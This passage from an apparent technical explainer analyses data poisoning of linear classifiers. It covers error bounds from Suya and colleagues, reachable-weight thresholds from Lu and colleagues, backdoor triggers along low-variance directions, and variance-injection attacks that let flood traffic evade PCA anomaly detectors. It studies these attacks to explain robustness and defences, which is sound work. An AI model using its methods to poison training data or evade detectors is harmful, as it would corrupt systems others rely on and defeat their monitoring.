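Poison can move the boundary farther when the classes have lower variance. If the class means are −2 and +2, poison with ε = 0.03 moves the boundary by 0.53 when the standard deviation is 0.3, but by only 0.12 when it is 1. The larger move still causes fewer than one error in a million, because the boundary remains almost five standard deviations from the nearer class mean.

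### Reversing the classifier

A reversed weight is much worse for the developer. With means at ±1, it raises the error to 84% when the standard deviation is 1 and to 99.96% when it is 0.3. Low variance therefore makes a successful reversal more harmful, but only slightly harder to achieve. With ε = 0.03, the theorem's condition requires u to be at least 53 at a standard deviation of 1 and at least 62 at 0.3.

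Even this small difference comes from fixing the size of the weight, a simplification whose removal Suya and colleagues leave to future work. If w can take any value, its sign depends on the slope of the loss at w = 0, where each point pulls on w by its label times its input. The clean points pull by 1 on average, and the poison pulls the other way by εu. The weight therefore reverses when εu exceeds 1, which for ε = 0.03 means u above about 33, whatever the standard deviation. A large distance between the classes, relative to the permitted range, protects the developer from a reversal.

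### Three quantities for real datasets

For inputs with many coordinates, Suya and colleagues train a classifier on clean data and project everything onto its weights θ. They define three quantities:

- The separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, or 2h_μ in the earlier notation.
- The spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class.
- The size of the permitted set is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted poisoned input can get.

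Their Theorem 5.7 bounds the error after the best possible attack. For the hinge loss, it is at most

(clean model's average loss on clean data) + ε(1 + size).

The proof compares the poisoned model with the clean one. A model's error never exceeds its average hinge loss, and the poisoned model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its error cannot exceed the clean model's total loss on the same data. The clean model's loss on the clean data is small when the classes are well separated and have little spread. If its boundary passes through the set of permitted poisoned points, its loss on any of those points is at most 1 plus the size of the set, so a narrow set keeps that loss low.

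The bound can be very loose. In the one-dimensional model with means at ±1, σ = 0.3, u = 5 and ε = 0.03, the bound on the error is 45%, while the exact worst case is 0.04%. A large bound therefore doesn't show that an attack exists, though a small one does guarantee robustness.

Suya and colleagues ran four published attacks with ε = 0.03 against linear support vector machines, trained with the hinge loss and a ridge penalty. The four attacks performed similarly to one another on each dataset, but their performance varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the result of the strongest attack. The two ratios are calculated from test inputs that the clean model classifies correctly.

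| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Increase (percentage points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dog and fish images) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam email) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
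| Enron without 3% of points near the boundary | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error doesn't predict vulnerability well. Adult resists poisoning despite having the highest clean error, while the filtered Enron data have the lowest but lose the most accuracy. Both ratios predict vulnerability better, but they mostly rise and fall together, so we can't tell from seven datasets how much of the protection comes from low spread. Where the ratios disagree, the permitted set seems to matter more. Dogfish has less spread relative to its separation than the 4-or-9 task, but its permitted set is wider, and it loses slightly more accuracy.

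The Gaussian model also fits Enron badly. With a separation of 1.18 times the spread, Gaussian scores would give a clean error of about 28%, not 2.9%.

A defence experiment on Enron comes closer to changing one quantity at a time. Filtering out extreme points raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18. The attack then raised the error by 25.6 points instead of 31.9. That is still about four times the damage on the 4-or-9 task, which has a similar permitted set relative to its separation but much less spread. This suggests that spread matters too, although the datasets differ in other ways. In a preliminary test on the 1-or-7 task, Suya and colleagues varied each factor while holding the other fixed, and vulnerability changed gradually. They describe their overall evidence as correlational and leave causation to later work.

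Better features can improve both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from increasingly well-trained image networks. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the damage fell. The correlation between the damage and each ratio was −0.98.

### Which variance, and for which goal

In this work, the relevant variance is θᵀCθ, the variance of the clean scores. For data on a line, this is the variance in the direction that separates the classes. In the backdoor theorems, the relevant variance is vᵀCv, the variance along the trigger, which may be at right angles to the class difference. Both can be small in the same dataset. For example, the 1-or-7 task resists indiscriminate poisoning, but every MNIST image has dark corners, where Gu and colleagues could plant a backdoor with one bright pixel.

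The two attackers also have different goals. As explained earlier, a weight t added along an eigenvector v at right angles to the class means raises a triggered score by αt but changes clean scores by a root-mean-square of only t·s_v. The backdoor attacker wants a large t, but the indiscriminate attacker, who must change clean scores, needs a large t·s_v.

The earlier least-squares formula shows which direction suits the indiscriminate attacker. Without a ridge penalty, ε copies of αv per clean point, with a residual of 1, give

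t = εα/(s_v² + εα²).

This weight is largest when s_v is 0, but then clean scores don't change. The change in clean scores is largest when s_v = α√ε, which is 0.22 for α = 1 and ε = 0.05. This attack therefore works best in a direction of intermediate variance, and the best variance rises with the length and amount of the poison.

Even there, the poison adds only ε/4 to the variance of the clean scores. For the classifier with h_μ = 1 and σ = 0.8, poisoning at ε = 0.05 raises the error from 10.6% to 10.8%. An indiscriminate attacker does more damage by counteracting the class signal.

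### Which models can an attacker induce?

The limit of ε/4 also holds for any other poison design. Lu and colleagues call weights θ reachable if some set of poisoned points makes the total gradient at θ zero. If g is the average clean gradient at θ, the poisoned points' gradients must average −g/ε.

In least squares with unrestricted labels, any positive amount of poison is enough. A poisoned point's gradient is (θᵀx − y)x, so the attacker can place x along g and choose the label y to give the gradient any length and either sign. With one poisoned point per 1,000 clean ones, the poisoned gradient must be 1,000 times as long as the clean one, which a sufficiently extreme label achieves. A ridge penalty only adds another fixed vector for the poison to cancel.

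Labels of ±1 remove this freedom. A poisoned point with margin z then contributes z(z − 1) to the inner product of θ with the gradient, which is never below −¼. Points with a negative margin or a margin above 1 push the weights away from θ, so only points with margins between 0 and 1 help to hold θ in place. By the general condition that Lu and colleagues prove for such losses, the attacker needs

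θᵀg ≤ ε/4.

If the target is the clean weights plus tv, with v as before, θᵀg equals t²s_v², which is the variance that the new weight adds to clean scores. The attacker therefore needs little poisoned data to induce a large weight along v if the clean data hardly vary there, but only because that weight does little harm to clean predictions. The earlier threshold for logistic regression has the same form, with 0.28ε in place of ε/4.

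These thresholds protect particular weights but not accuracy. Reversing all of a classifier's clean weights and multiplying them by 0.001 produces the same mistakes as reversing them at full size, but keeps θᵀg close to zero. If poisoned inputs can lie arbitrarily far away, any positive ε is therefore enough to induce some reversed classifier. On a line, this follows from the earlier condition εu > 1, because u has no limit.

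Experiments by Lu and colleagues confirm how much the permitted range matters. They damaged a model's weights directly, then searched for poisoned inputs that would make training produce those weights. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, poison with ε = 0.03 reduced accuracy by about 23 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for an earlier attack. When they clipped the poisoned inputs to the range of the clean data, the reduction in accuracy shrank to 11 points.

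That is still well above the 2 to 7 points that Suya and colleagues measured on pairs of digits. Ten classes may be easier to confuse than two, but they did not test this attack, so the best attack might cause larger increases than they measured.

### Detectors that keep the high-variance directions

Low variance can also hinder an attacker who controls the test input, if the model treats variance differently. For example, an older type of anomaly detector uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which normal data vary most. It treats the top few as "normal" and raises an alarm when too much of a new measurement lies outside them.

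In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked such a detector using traffic data from Abilene, a US backbone network. Four directions captured most of the variance. Before flooding a victim with traffic along one route, the attacker sends extra traffic of varying volume along that route while the detector is learning. The retained directions then tilt towards the route, so less of the later flood lies outside them. An attacker who could see only the traffic on the link where they entered the network raised the chance of evading detection from 3.7% to 28% by increasing average traffic by 10%. In a simulation, an attacker who raised the average traffic on the attacked links by 5% a week reached a 50% chance of evasion in three weeks.

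If the extra traffic is unrelated to normal traffic and runs along an eigenvector v, poison of length α raises the variance along v from s_v² to s_v² + φ(1 − φ)α². The detector starts to keep v only when this new variance exceeds the smallest variance among the directions it currently keeps, so the attack needs longer poison when the clean variance along v is lower. If the smallest kept variance is 4 and φ = 5%, a direction with a clean variance of 3 needs poison of length 4.6, and one with a clean variance of 0.04 needs a length of 9.1.

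Poison does not have to raise the variance along v above that of a retained direction if the extra traffic rises and falls with normal traffic. The more successful of the simple strategies that Rubinstein and colleagues tested works this way, adding more traffic when the link is already busy. In a two-dimensional example with one retained direction of variance 4, suppose the attacker adds half of each point's component in that direction to its component along v. If the clean variance along v is 0.04, the poison raises it only to 1.04, still well below 4. But the retained direction tilts by 27 degrees, and 20% of the squared length of a later attack along v then counts as normal. With a clean variance of 3, the tilt would be 45 degrees and the share 50%, so low variance still helps the defender.

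Poison can also loosen the alarm threshold, because the detector sets it from the variation left over in the training data. A trigger of length 1 at φ = 5% adds 0.0475 to the variance along v. If v is the only direction left out and the leftovers are Gaussian, this raises the permitted deviation by 48% when the clean variance is 0.04, but by less than 1% when it is 3. Low variance therefore makes the detector easier to distort in this way, although the permitted deviation is still smaller in absolute terms than with high variance.

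Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) found in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that keeping more directions does not solve the problem. Each additional direction has less variance than the ones before it, so unrelated poison has less variance to exceed. Their later defence replaces the variance with a measure based on medians, which a minority of extreme points can change much less.
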